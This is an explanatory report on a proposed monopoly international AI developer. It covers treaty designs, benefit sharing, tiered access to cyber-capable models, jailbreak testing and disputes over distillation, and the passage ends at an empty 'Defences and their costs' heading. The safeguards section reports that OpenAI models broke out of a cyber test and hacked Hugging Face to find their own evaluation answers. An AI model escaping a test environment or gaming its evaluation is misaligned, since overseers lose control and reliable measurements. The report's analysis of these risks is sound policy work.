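# Sharing models, revenues and scientific results from a monopoly international AI developer

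## What a sole international AI developer is, and what it would have to share

A sole international AI developer is a proposed organisation, run jointly by a group of governments, that would have the exclusive right to train the most capable AI models. Its member states would ban all other such training, whether by private companies or national programmes. In return, the organisation would share some of the benefits of its models, in the form of access to the models, medicines and other products, scientific findings or money. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several versions of the idea since 2023, but no government has adopted one.

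An AI model of the kind at issue consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process text, images and other data for weeks or months, gradually adjusting the weights until the model predicts the data well. The usual measure of a run's size is its number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating point operations). The finished weights are a file, and whoever obtains it can copy, run and alter the model. A developer that wants to stay in control therefore keeps the weights on its own computers and sells API access, which lets customers send requests over a network and get answers back. The developer can monitor this traffic, limit it or cut a customer off.

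Most of the proposals apply the ban to training runs. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, reason that an audit of a finished model may come too late, since a system can acquire dangerous abilities while it trains. Computing power is also physical and easier to detect than data or algorithms, and cloud companies already record the size of their customers' runs. Governments would therefore agree on a compute threshold, measured in FLOP, above which only the sole developer may train. Hausenloy et al. concede that this works only as long as compute remains a good proxy for ability, and they would lower the threshold over time because better algorithms get the same ability from a smaller run.

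The benefits compensate states for accepting a ban on building frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability reached so far. A state with a leading AI industry also gives up a business and a source of military strength. How much a state should want in exchange depends on what the organisation ends up making. Most of the proposals look ahead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) defines as AI able to do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. If a single organisation owned such a system, its terms for sharing the system would affect every national economy.

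### The main designs

MAGIC, the purest version of a sole international developer, would be one highly secure facility, possibly in a neutral country such as Singapore. Hausenloy and his co-authors want a global moratorium on advanced training anywhere else, though work on narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would continue as before. They suggest a threshold of 10^24 FLOP. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), written for the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, describes this as roughly the size of ChatGPT. Miotti adds a middle tier between a lower "danger" threshold and the moratorium threshold, where companies could train only under the supervision of MAGIC or a regulator it had certified.

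The MAGIC paper is more specific about the order in which benefits would be shared than about the amounts. The facility would begin with narrow systems for particular scientific problems, so the paper predicts that its first outputs would be discoveries, like the protein structures predicted by AlphaFold. Sharing such knowledge with one more country costs almost nothing, so all signatories could have it equally. General-purpose systems would come later, and only once the facility judged them safe. The paper predicts that these would create enormous economic value and says the gains will need equitable distribution, but it offers no formula. Sharing these systems would also cost more, because every answer uses chips and electricity. The paper proposes isolating the laboratory from the internet, which would make it far easier to publish a protein structure than to serve a model to millions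 of users.

In 2024 ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti founded and runs, published *A Narrow Path*, a plan in three phases. First, new laws would prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) for 20 years. Second, international institutions would keep geopolitical rivalry from undermining the restriction. Third, humanity could work on the science of powerful AI that stays under human control. In its summary of the plan, ControlAI presents an end to disease and extreme poverty as a possible benefit, but it names no laboratory to do the work and gives no rule for dividing the results. The large rewards would come only in the last phase, so a government deciding whether to sign would be weighing an immediate restriction against distant gains.

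*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, describes a much milder body. Its Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership of governments and companies that buys or builds advanced AI and distributes it to societies the market serves badly. For example, a private model may not work in the local language, its price may be too high, or its owner may allow only shallow access for fear of imitators. The Collaborative is modelled on Gavi, which funds vaccination in poor countries partly through bulk contracts with drug makers.

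The Collaborative does not ban development by others, so it is not a sole developer. It is relevant here because Ho and colleagues suggest, "more speculatively", that membership and access to its technology could reward countries for accepting stricter regulation or limits on military AI. A sole developer would offer the same kind of bargain, but countries would give up more. Ho and colleagues also identify a problem that affects every later design. The systems most worth sharing are general-purpose, so the capabilities that make them useful to a hospital may also make them useful to an attacker.

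Forethought, a research organisation, proposes an "Intelsat for AGI". Its founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to making advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could join later, and very large companies could buy non-voting shares. The organisation would contract existing AI companies to develop the models, which it would own. Members would share the profit in proportion to their investment, and countries that stayed outside but kept to the training limit would get some of the benefits too. Forethought describes the proposal as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

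Forethought's proposal sets its threshold at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's. One part of the proposal has members forbid all frontier training outside the project, but the draft treaty would let a member train above the threshold if the organisation approves and can verify that the new model will not be able to automate AI research to any meaningful degree. Taken at face value, MAGIC's threshold would make one laboratory responsible for every model larger than the ChatGPT of 2023, including those behind services that people now buy from companies every day. Forethought's would leave a big commercial industry in place below the threshold, so the sole developer would have to share only what that industry could not supply.

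Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built it alone, but wanted a Cold War success that reached developing countries and feared that AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly for rich countries. Congress created a company, COMSAT, in 1962 to lead the project, and in 1964 the United States, European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Members contributed capital and paid for the capacity they used. They received satellite service, a return on their capital and free access to inventions and technical data. Their firms could also win contracts in proportion to investment where price and quality were competitive. Votes were allocated by usage, which gave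 the United States 60.1 per cent at the start, but important decisions also needed some allied votes.

Intelsat's network covered every continent by 1969. Definitive agreements replaced the interim ones in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent and opened a way for regional satellite systems, which the interim agreements had disallowed. National and regional satellites began to compete with Intelsat, followed later by fibre-optic cable. Intelsat was privatised in 2001, largely because developed countries no longer supported it.

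Intelsat is a good precedent for sharing because service, money and technical knowledge all flowed through one organisation to members of very unequal power. It is less informative about keeping a dangerous technology exclusive. Forethought acknowledges that AGI has higher stakes and more important military uses. Using a satellite also did not help anyone copy it, whereas querying an AI model can. Intelsat's near-monopoly lasted a little over a decade, and its members agreed to loosen it.

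| Design | Who may join | What it bans | What it shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, from Hausenloy and colleagues | All states, by treaty; only selected researchers work inside | Training above about 10^24 FLOP anywhere else | Scientific breakthroughs first, later the economic gains, among signatories |
| *A Narrow Path*, from ControlAI | No membership rule in the summary | Superintelligence, for 20 years | Hopes for health, energy and prosperity; no mechanism in the summary |
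| Frontier AI Collaborative, from Ho and colleagues | Governments and companies, in partnership | Nothing | Suitable AI systems at fair prices, with training and infrastructure |
| Intelsat for AGI, from Forethought | Nine founding states; other states and very large companies by investment | Training above 10^27 FLOP without approval | Profit, votes and chips for members; paid API access, AI-made products and some profit for compliant outsiders |

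### What there is to share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, published in 2025 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, supplies the usual vocabulary. It defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to the economic and wider social benefits of AI. Benefits can be shared as resources, such as computing power or data, as access to AI systems, or as a portion of the financial proceeds. The paper was written with today's world in mind, in which many developers sell AI tools that drug companies, universities and software firms use to make things. A sole developer could keep its best model in-house, do the inventing itself and release only the results, as MAGIC is meant to do at first. Products and knowledge therefore need to be added to GovAI's three forms.

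Of the five, resources are the hardest to reconcile with the ban, since the chips a country needs to run useful applications are the same ones it would need for a forbidden training run. The MAGIC proposal would have members restrict exports of such chips to states outside the treaty or in breach of it. It mentions, as a substitute, a "compute bank" that lends computing power remotely and monitors how borrowers use it. Forethought, by contrast, makes the right to buy frontier chips a privilege of membership.

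With API access, the organisation keeps the weights and can withdraw access. This protects the ban but makes the benefit less secure for states that rely on it. Sharing money carries no danger of misuse, but the organisation must first make a profit. Finished vaccines are also safe to share, but receiving them does not teach a country to make the next one. Some research findings could be dangerous to share. If MAGIC's researchers found a way to get today's abilities out of much smaller models and published it, others could apply the method to the largest existing models and leap ahead. Hausenloy and colleagues want the organisation to vet its findings before sharing them with other researchers, even those from signatory countries.

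GovAI also distinguishes the motives behind benefit sharing: economic development, technological self-determination for poorer countries, and geopolitical aims such as partnership on AI governance. A sole developer serves the geopolitical aims most directly, because it shares benefits to hold a treaty together. It conflicts with self-determination, because the treaty forbids countries from building and controlling their own advanced AI, and no amount of API access can fully replace that.

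### Distribution without a market

Today a government or company that dislikes one developer's prices or conditions can switch to another or download a model with published weights, and no authority decides how much AI each country gets. Above the compute threshold, the sole developer would have no rivals, so its governing board would decide who may use the best models, at what price and for which purposes. A country that thought these decisions unfair could only argue, or leave and break the ban.

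Forethought's draft treaty gives an idea of what such politics would look like. "Major decisions" need two thirds of the votes, and they include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, whether to pass its intellectual property to private companies, and whether an outside country still qualifies for benefits. Everything else needs a simple majority. The price of access is not on the list of major decisions and the United States would hold more than half the votes, so on a literal reading it alone could set what the rest of the world pays. Forethought defends the American majority by arguing that the United States might agree to join only on that condition.

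Members would also disagree about prices. Those that had invested heavily would gain from high prices, which raise their dividends, while countries that mainly use the models would want low ones. Intelsat faced a similar conflict. Its rules required it to charge the same prices everywhere, so when competitors forced prices down in rich countries, poor countries paid less too. A sole developer could write the same rule into its charter, but it would have no competitors to push the common price down.

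The monopoly would cover only models above the threshold. Companies could go on selling models below it, and these would improve. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. To the extent that this fall comes from better algorithms rather than cheaper chips, a fixed threshold would let rivals gradually approach the performance of the sole developer's models. Lowering the threshold would protect both the ban and the monopoly, but it would also take models away from people already using them, so each reduction would reopen the question of what they get in return.

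### Where the idea stands in late 2026

The public argument has since moved towards prohibition. Miotti, who helped to design MAGIC, now campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) and, in September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation for a permanent ban that same month, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, while letting people keep the safe AI applications they already have. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors want to slow the race by spreading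 development over perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A treaty that only prohibits or delays avoids most of the difficulties of distribution, because it creates no new models to distribute, but it also gives up the inducement that MAGIC depended on.

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI published a different proposal, in a statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) confirms the date and authorship. Altman and Brockman call for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and for shared standards requiring a developer to show adequate safeguards before it passes each threshold of capability. Within those limits they want room for a number of successful firms, and they reject a contest that leaves a "sole winner".

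Altman and Brockman were writing about companies, not an international body, but their reasons would apply to one too. They hold that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a market with room for OpenAI. But Forethought, which has no such stake, lists concentration and abuse of power, along with reduced innovation, as drawbacks of its own proposal when comparing it with regulated private enterprise.

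## Who may use the models: access by tier

The governing board of a sole developer would need rules for who may use its models and how much of their capability each user gets. AI companies already set such rules for their riskiest models, usually through tiered access, which gives different classes of user different capabilities, safeguards or prices. Companies are an imperfect guide for an international body because they answer to owners and home governments. But they have faced the same tradeoff, since more access makes a model more useful and leaves its developer with less control.

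### From an app to the weights

The weakest form of access is a consumer application such as ChatGPT, where a user types questions and reads the answers. The developer writes the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, chooses its tools, caps the number of messages and can close accounts. Users get little beyond the answers themselves, though a single answer may be enough to cause harm if it explains something dangerous. States can also build little on an app, since a health ministry cannot connect it to patient records or turn it into its own service.

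An API removes that limit. A ministry's programmers can put the model inside a clinic's records system or a tax helpline. The developer still receives every request but may not know who made it, because the requests come through the ministry's software. Requests can also arrive by the million, which makes distillation (training another model on the answers) practical. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with defences against misuse and copying. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen the traffic for distillation and for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user receives a notice. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

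Vetted customers can get an API with fewer safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, at the same price, with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic offered it first through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that secure critical software. Security teams can use it to write working attacks that prove a flaw is real. Anthropic can still read the logs and end access, but perhaps only after the harm is done, so preventing misuse depends on choosing customers well. A dishonest employee or a stolen password would give an attacker access to the model.

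Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on the customer's own examples, such as a national legal code or texts in a neglected language. A developer can offer it through an API without releasing the weights. Stauffacher argues in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (ICT4Peace Foundation, 2026) that adapting open models would give poorer countries most of the developmental value of AI at a fraction of the cost of building their own. A sole developer would have reason to be careful, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's learned refusals even when the examples are harmless. It would have to repeat its safety tests on every adapted version or limit how far customers can change the model's behaviour, which GovAI notes is possible through an API.

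A state that runs a model on its own servers keeps a copy of the weights in its own data centre. It can keep its requests private from anyone abroad, and a foreign supplier cannot end its access simply by cutting the connection. However, the developer loses its logs, its classifiers can screen the traffic only if the state keeps them running, and the weights can be stolen from one more place. Some technical measures might reduce these problems. In a pilot that Google DeepMind (2026) described, an outside evaluator tested a Gemini model without seeing its weights, while Google could not see the test prompts. A similar arrangement might let a state use a model in private, but the developer could not check the prompts for misuse.

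Forethought proposes that its "Intelsat for AGI" encrypt the weights, if technically feasible, and give each founding member a part, so that decryption would need the consent of two thirds of the founders. Leaders of all the founding states would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. These measures are meant to stop the United States, which would host half the computing power, from seizing the project. They would also mean that no member could rely on the copy of the weights on its own soil during a dispute with the others.

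Releasing the weights gives up all control over the model, since anyone who holds them can remove the safeguards without the developer seeing it. GovAI points out that restricting or recalling capabilities becomes practically impossible once they have spread this widely. Releasing the weights would also weaken the ban, since a holder could improve a frontier model with a training run below the compute threshold.

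Forethought's draft requires a two-thirds vote to release weights. If all equity carried votes, the United States would have 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, just enough to approve a release without anyone else's votes. The United States alone could then block any release.

### How a developer assigns tiers

Tiering starts with tests of what a model can do without safeguards. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on predicting how genetic changes affect the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use as carriers. Mythos 5 outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained it for this task. The same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore treated biology and chemistry as a risk class, and Fable 5 sends most requests in those subjects to the weaker model.

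Test results alone do not determine where to draw the line between tiers. At the start of June 2026, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of Mythos's cyber abilities. By 9 June it had judged its new classifiers good enough for Fable 5's general release. That judgement may have been sound, but the company made it itself. A sole developer would have no rivals to hurry it, though members eager for access might press just as hard.

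Once a developer has identified a risky subject, it looks at who is asking and why. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the merger of Project Glasswing and an older vetting scheme into three tiers, each of which includes the company's most capable models. The rules below come from Anthropic's help page for the merged scheme, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

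| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

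Individuals prove their identity with a government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, while organisations provide a legal name, address and registration number. Red Team applicants must also attest that they run background checks and control the devices and networks their staff use. Anthropic generally requires customers to let it retain their data, and it may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It prohibits extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data in every tier.

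Anthropic tested the effect of these settings on one model, Claude Opus 5.5, using a benchmark of multistage cyber operations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results for ten challenges with five attempts at each. For an ordinary user, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they blocked 46, and the model completed the other four. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34. A developer can evidently give the same weights very different practical abilities. The four successes under Defense Access also suggest that the tiers do not fully separate defensive from offensive use, since a Defense account is the easiest to obtain.

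Other companies do much the same. For its *Fairwind Program*, Google DeepMind checks an organisation's security history and record of ethical operations. It admits only the organisation's internal security teams, requires the organisation to track their use, and forbids resale. Google used Fairwind for the limited first release of Gemini 4 Argon, its newest frontier model, in September 2026. OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders in April, according to AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter.

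### Four requests for the same model

Suppose a sole developer adopted Anthropic's rules for a model that is good at finding software flaws, and a hospital, a national cyber agency, a start-up and a defence ministry all asked to use it.

A hospital that wants to find vulnerabilities in its network before criminals do could use Defense Access, the tier that Anthropic says suits most operators of critical infrastructure. The hospital would have to use multi-factor authentication and replace its API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys for this tier. A small hospital with an overworked IT department might well be unable to meet these conditions. It could instead buy a managed service, in which a security firm's staff use the model and pass on only findings they have reviewed.

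The national cyber agency simulates attacks, so it needs Red Team Access. It would name its team's leader and headcount, confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test, and offer evidence of skill such as professional certificates. Simulated attacks on the power grid might need Specialized Access, where Anthropic reviews every applicant with the US government. A sole developer would need a different reviewer, because few agencies would describe the weak points of their grid to a rival member's officials. The developer's logs would be nearly as sensitive, since a month of the agency's requests could amount to a list of the country's unrepaired flaws. Anthropic is preparing a system that lets eligible customers keep the retained data in cloud infrastructure they control, which would partly solve this problem.

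The start-up's access depends on its business. If it only wants to check its own code, the public model is enough. If it sells penetration tests and lacks a recognised credential, it must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show recent client work. A new firm would therefore have to wait while established competitors used the better model. If it wants to sell a product that lets customers prompt the model directly, Anthropic does not yet take applications, presumably because it could not vet those customers.

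The defence ministry might make the same request as the cyber agency, and it could qualify as a government red team testing its own networks. But an exploit that works on the ministry's own router also works on an identical router in a neighbouring country. The developer can watch the ministry write the exploit but cannot see where the ministry later uses it. Anthropic prohibits unauthorised attacks, and its customers' enemies have no vote in its decisions. A sole developer, by contrast, might have both the ministry and the neighbour on its governing board. It could limit every ministry to Defense Access or require ministries to report each flaw to the software's maker, but either rule would reduce what a military power gains by joining.

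### How well the safeguards hold

Most of the available evidence on how well safeguards work comes from the developers. Anthropic reports that outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, and found none. One partner sent Fable 5 harmful cyber requests, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a short initial testing period. Anthropic thinks it is likely impossible to prevent such jailbreaks entirely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale.

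These tests do not give a failure rate that a treaty could rely on. A thousand hours is a lot for a bounty hunter, but an intelligence service could spend far more. Attackers would also have more incentive to break into a sole developer's model, since there would be no comparable model elsewhere.

Safeguards also fail by blocking legitimate work. Anthropic's classifiers trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of Fable 5 sessions on average, but the disruption falls mainly on the biologists, chemists and security researchers whose subjects they cover. The frontier model is often unavailable to these researchers.

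User tiers also don't address harm that a model causes without a malicious user. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey note in *Access is Not Safety* that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a cyber test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers to their own evaluation. No customer was involved. A sole developer could still face this risk in its own laboratory even if it vetted every hospital and ministry perfectly.

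### Sharing out scarce computing power

Approval to use a model helps a state little if the developer lacks the chips to answer its requests. Anthropic expected heavy demand for Fable 5 and rationed it by type of contract. Customers who paid by use had full access from the first day. Subscribers had it at no extra cost only until 22 June. After that, they would have to buy credits until Anthropic had enough capacity to include it in subscriptions again.

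Google ranks cyber defenders first for access to Gemini 4 Argon, followed by paid API customers and subscribers to its expensive Ultra plan. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* found no date for a public release. If a sole developer ranked states this way, those with strong security agencies and large budgets would get access first.

An international body could reserve part of its capacity for national quotas instead. GovAI leaves open whether states should get equal shares, shares by population or more for the least developed. Forethought has a compromise for the equity it sets aside for compliant states, half divided equally between countries and half by population, and the same rule could divide computing time:

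country's share = ½ × (1 ÷ number of countries) + ½ × (its population ÷ total population)

With 190 countries, India would get about 9 per cent of the reserve and a state of one million people about 0.27 per cent. Both could reasonably complain, because the small state would get some forty times more per head and India over thirty times more in total. A quota also does nothing for people who cannot use it, and about a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access, according to GovAI.

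The alternative is to let states buy as much as they like at prices that vary with income. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. GovAI calculated in 2025 that a million input tokens and a million output tokens on a leading model of the time cost $18, or about 9 per cent of monthly GDP per head in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. The same quantity costs $60 on Fable 5, which would be about 30 per cent of the same monthly figure in India and 57 per cent in Ethiopia. On Argon it will cost $24 after an introductory period. Older models get cheaper, but the price of the best model has not fallen steadily towards what poor users can pay.

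Netflix and Microsoft already charge different prices in different countries. GovAI doubts that AI companies will cut prices much further in poor countries, partly because some already sell at a loss, and it warns that users could fake their location to get the lower price. A sole developer could more easily vary its prices by country, because no competitor could undercut its high price in rich countries and the identity checks it needs for security would also expose false locations. Its investors would have to accept lower dividends.

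Equal prices and quotas would not give every country equal service. Stauffacher observes that developers train their models overwhelmingly on English, Chinese and a few other languages, so quality is lowest where development needs are greatest. Models also tend to break text in poorly represented languages into more tokens, so the same request costs more. A sole developer could correct this by paying for data in those languages, but it would have to do so before training, when the countries concerned may have little say.

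The location of the data centres also matters. Stauffacher reports that attacks on large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict. Forethought would place all of its project's computers in founding member states, which helps security but leaves every other country dependent on distant machines. Regional data centres would spread the risk of disruption but would mean more sites to guard.

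### A hierarchy of states

Many governments would object to access tiers that ranked countries. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey describe how Sweden and its neighbours get the strongest cyber tools from a private company under licence from a foreign government, which can revoke their access, as the US order suspending European access to Mythos in June 2026 showed. They recommend that mid-sized states pool their resources and train their own frontier models. A ban on outside training would rule that out, so these states' objection to a sole developer would be stronger than their objection to Anthropic.

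GovAI compares tiered access to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose division between nuclear and non-nuclear states has caused lasting resentment. It also says that a state that comes to rely on foreign AI for its economy and public services may have to accept unrelated demands to keep its access.

The main reply is that uniform access would settle at the lowest level that is safe for everyone. On Anthropic's benchmark, the safeguards at that level blocked all 50 attempts, which protects against attackers but also denies defenders the tool. The loss to defenders could be considerable. Tolomia's (2026) *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* reports that Glasswing began with about 50 organisations and that Anthropic decided in June to expand it to roughly 200. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April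 and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That number comes from Anthropic's survey of some partners, and we cannot tell from it how many flaws a weaker model would have found or how many the owners have repaired. Even so, it is hard to argue that those teams should have waited until every organisation in the world could have the same access.

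Restricted access can also benefit people outside the programme. When a partner repairs a widely used program, everyone who installs the update is safer, even in countries with no access. This benefit does not extend to software used in only one country. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that a small number of undisclosed Indian organisations have access, so most Indian institutions cannot tell whether anyone is checking the systems they depend on.

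Much of the objection would no longer apply if tiers depended on the use and the user's precautions, so that a hospital in Nairobi faced the same test as one in Ohio. Such a test could still favour rich countries. The evidence Anthropic accepts includes recognised security certificates, the cybersecurity section of an annual report and a bug bounty programme that has paid researchers for at least a year. Organisations in poor countries are less likely to have any of these, however carefully they work. A sole developer could pay for training and certification out of its revenue. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a small precedent, $35 million in credits for groups that help volunteers secure open-source software.

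At the top tier, a reviewer must decide which governments may hold a tool for attacking power grids, a problem that money would not solve. Anthropic makes that decision with one government, but a sole developer would have to make it with many, including applicants and possible targets.

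## Copying a model through its outputs

Access rules limit who may use a sole developer's models, but users keep the answers and can train other models on them. AI researchers call this distillation. A user sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, saves the replies, and trains a weaker model, the student, to give similar ones. The user doesn't need the teacher's weights and skips much of the expensive work of finding out how to produce good answers.

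AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller versions that cost less to run. A sole developer might do the same to serve poorer members cheaply, but its customers could also distil its models. Every answer it shares could be used to train a copy, so generous access would gradually erode the monopoly that the ban protects. Copies also lose the original's safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that the safeguards built into Claude do not carry over to models distilled from it.

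### How much ability transfers

Student models learn most from a teacher model's reasoning, the working it writes out before it answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, on material from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Before training, the student solved 0.76 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions. Training on questions and bare answers raised its score to 3.43 per cent, and training on the teachers' worked solutions raised it to 52 to 55 per cent.

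The gains were much smaller on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Training on bare answers raised the student's score from 1 to 11 per cent, and training on worked solutions raised it only to between 12 and 16 per cent, depending on the teacher. A small student can apparently learn a method for routine problems without gaining the depth that hard ones require. Larger students may do better, so the experiment is a poor guide to what a well-equipped state could copy.

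Anthropic is more worried, based on its own tests. It found that distillation can bring large gains in coding, logical reasoning and tasks that require software tools, from fewer exchanges than were used in the copying campaigns it has detected. It also found that a distilled model can help someone acquire dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything. If that is right, a sole developer could block every dangerous question and still leak dangerous ability through its answers to ordinary ones. Anthropic gives no figures for these findings, and it would benefit commercially from tougher action against copying.

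### What copying costs

A model's answers are cheap to collect. Ten million answers of 2,000 tokens each come to 20 billion tokens, which cost $400,000 at $20 per million. Academic experiments use far less. *ReAD* (2026), a study of how training a student model in one ability changes its others, describes budgets of 20 million to 150 million tokens, or $400 to $3,000 at the same price. A copier also has to pay for engineers, chips and a reasonably capable student to start from.

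Raising the price to prevent copying would drive away most of the sole developer's legitimate users long before it deterred a determined state. If the developer charged a hundred times as much, the copier's bill would be $40 million, which a large company or a government could still afford. A clinic would pay $4 for an answer that had cost it 4 cents.

### The dispute over Chinese developers

The largest claims about copying come from American AI companies, which accuse Chinese competitors of copying on an industrial scale. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a US House committee a memo about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had rivalled American products a year earlier. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek in the memo of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories. The News reported that OpenAI also alleged that DeepSeek employees had written code to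 collect the outputs of US models for distillation.

Anthropic followed on 23 February with *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributed more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese companies. One of them, MiniMax, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. In June Anthropic told senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. By September Anthropic was reporting even larger numbers.

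| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
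| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

At 2,000 tokens per exchange and $20 per million tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $6 million. But outsiders cannot check the counts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, describes them as allegations by the provider. Anthropic attributes the campaigns with "high confidence" based on account data that it has not published in full.

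The US government has taken the companies' side. According to ASIS International, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned in an April memo that foreign developers could use distillation to match American models on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, and could deliberately strip out security protocols. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI described distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and judged that the Chinese government probably knew about it (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). They also called DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the cost of data obtained by distillation.

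The advisory's list of models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3 oddly includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3.

DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about OpenAI's memo. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a later accusation from Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The Chinese government has rejected the American claims and threatened "countermeasures" if Washington uses them to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

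Critics also point out that American companies took other people's work. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026). Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. A sole developer would face the same complaint if it trained on writing from around the world and then banned others from training on its outputs.

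### How far copying explains the narrow gap

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the frontier by about four months. Just Security puts the average lag of Chinese models since 2023 at about seven months. It notes that the United States has about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14 per cent. It also cites a Brookings Institution view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese companies get so close with so much less computing power.

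Chinese engineering, published research and cheaper training methods have also helped narrow the American lead. SCSP recognises real Chinese engineering gains and cautions that benchmark scores cannot separate them from the effects of copying. Its chart of Epoch's capability index shows the American lead shrinking from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widening to 9 by November 2025. According to the US agencies, copying continued while the lead was widening.

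A sole developer could not assume a four-month lead. The ban would stop today's followers from training large models of their own, but it would also give them more reason to copy, since copying would be one of the few ways left to approach the frontier.

### Defences and their costs

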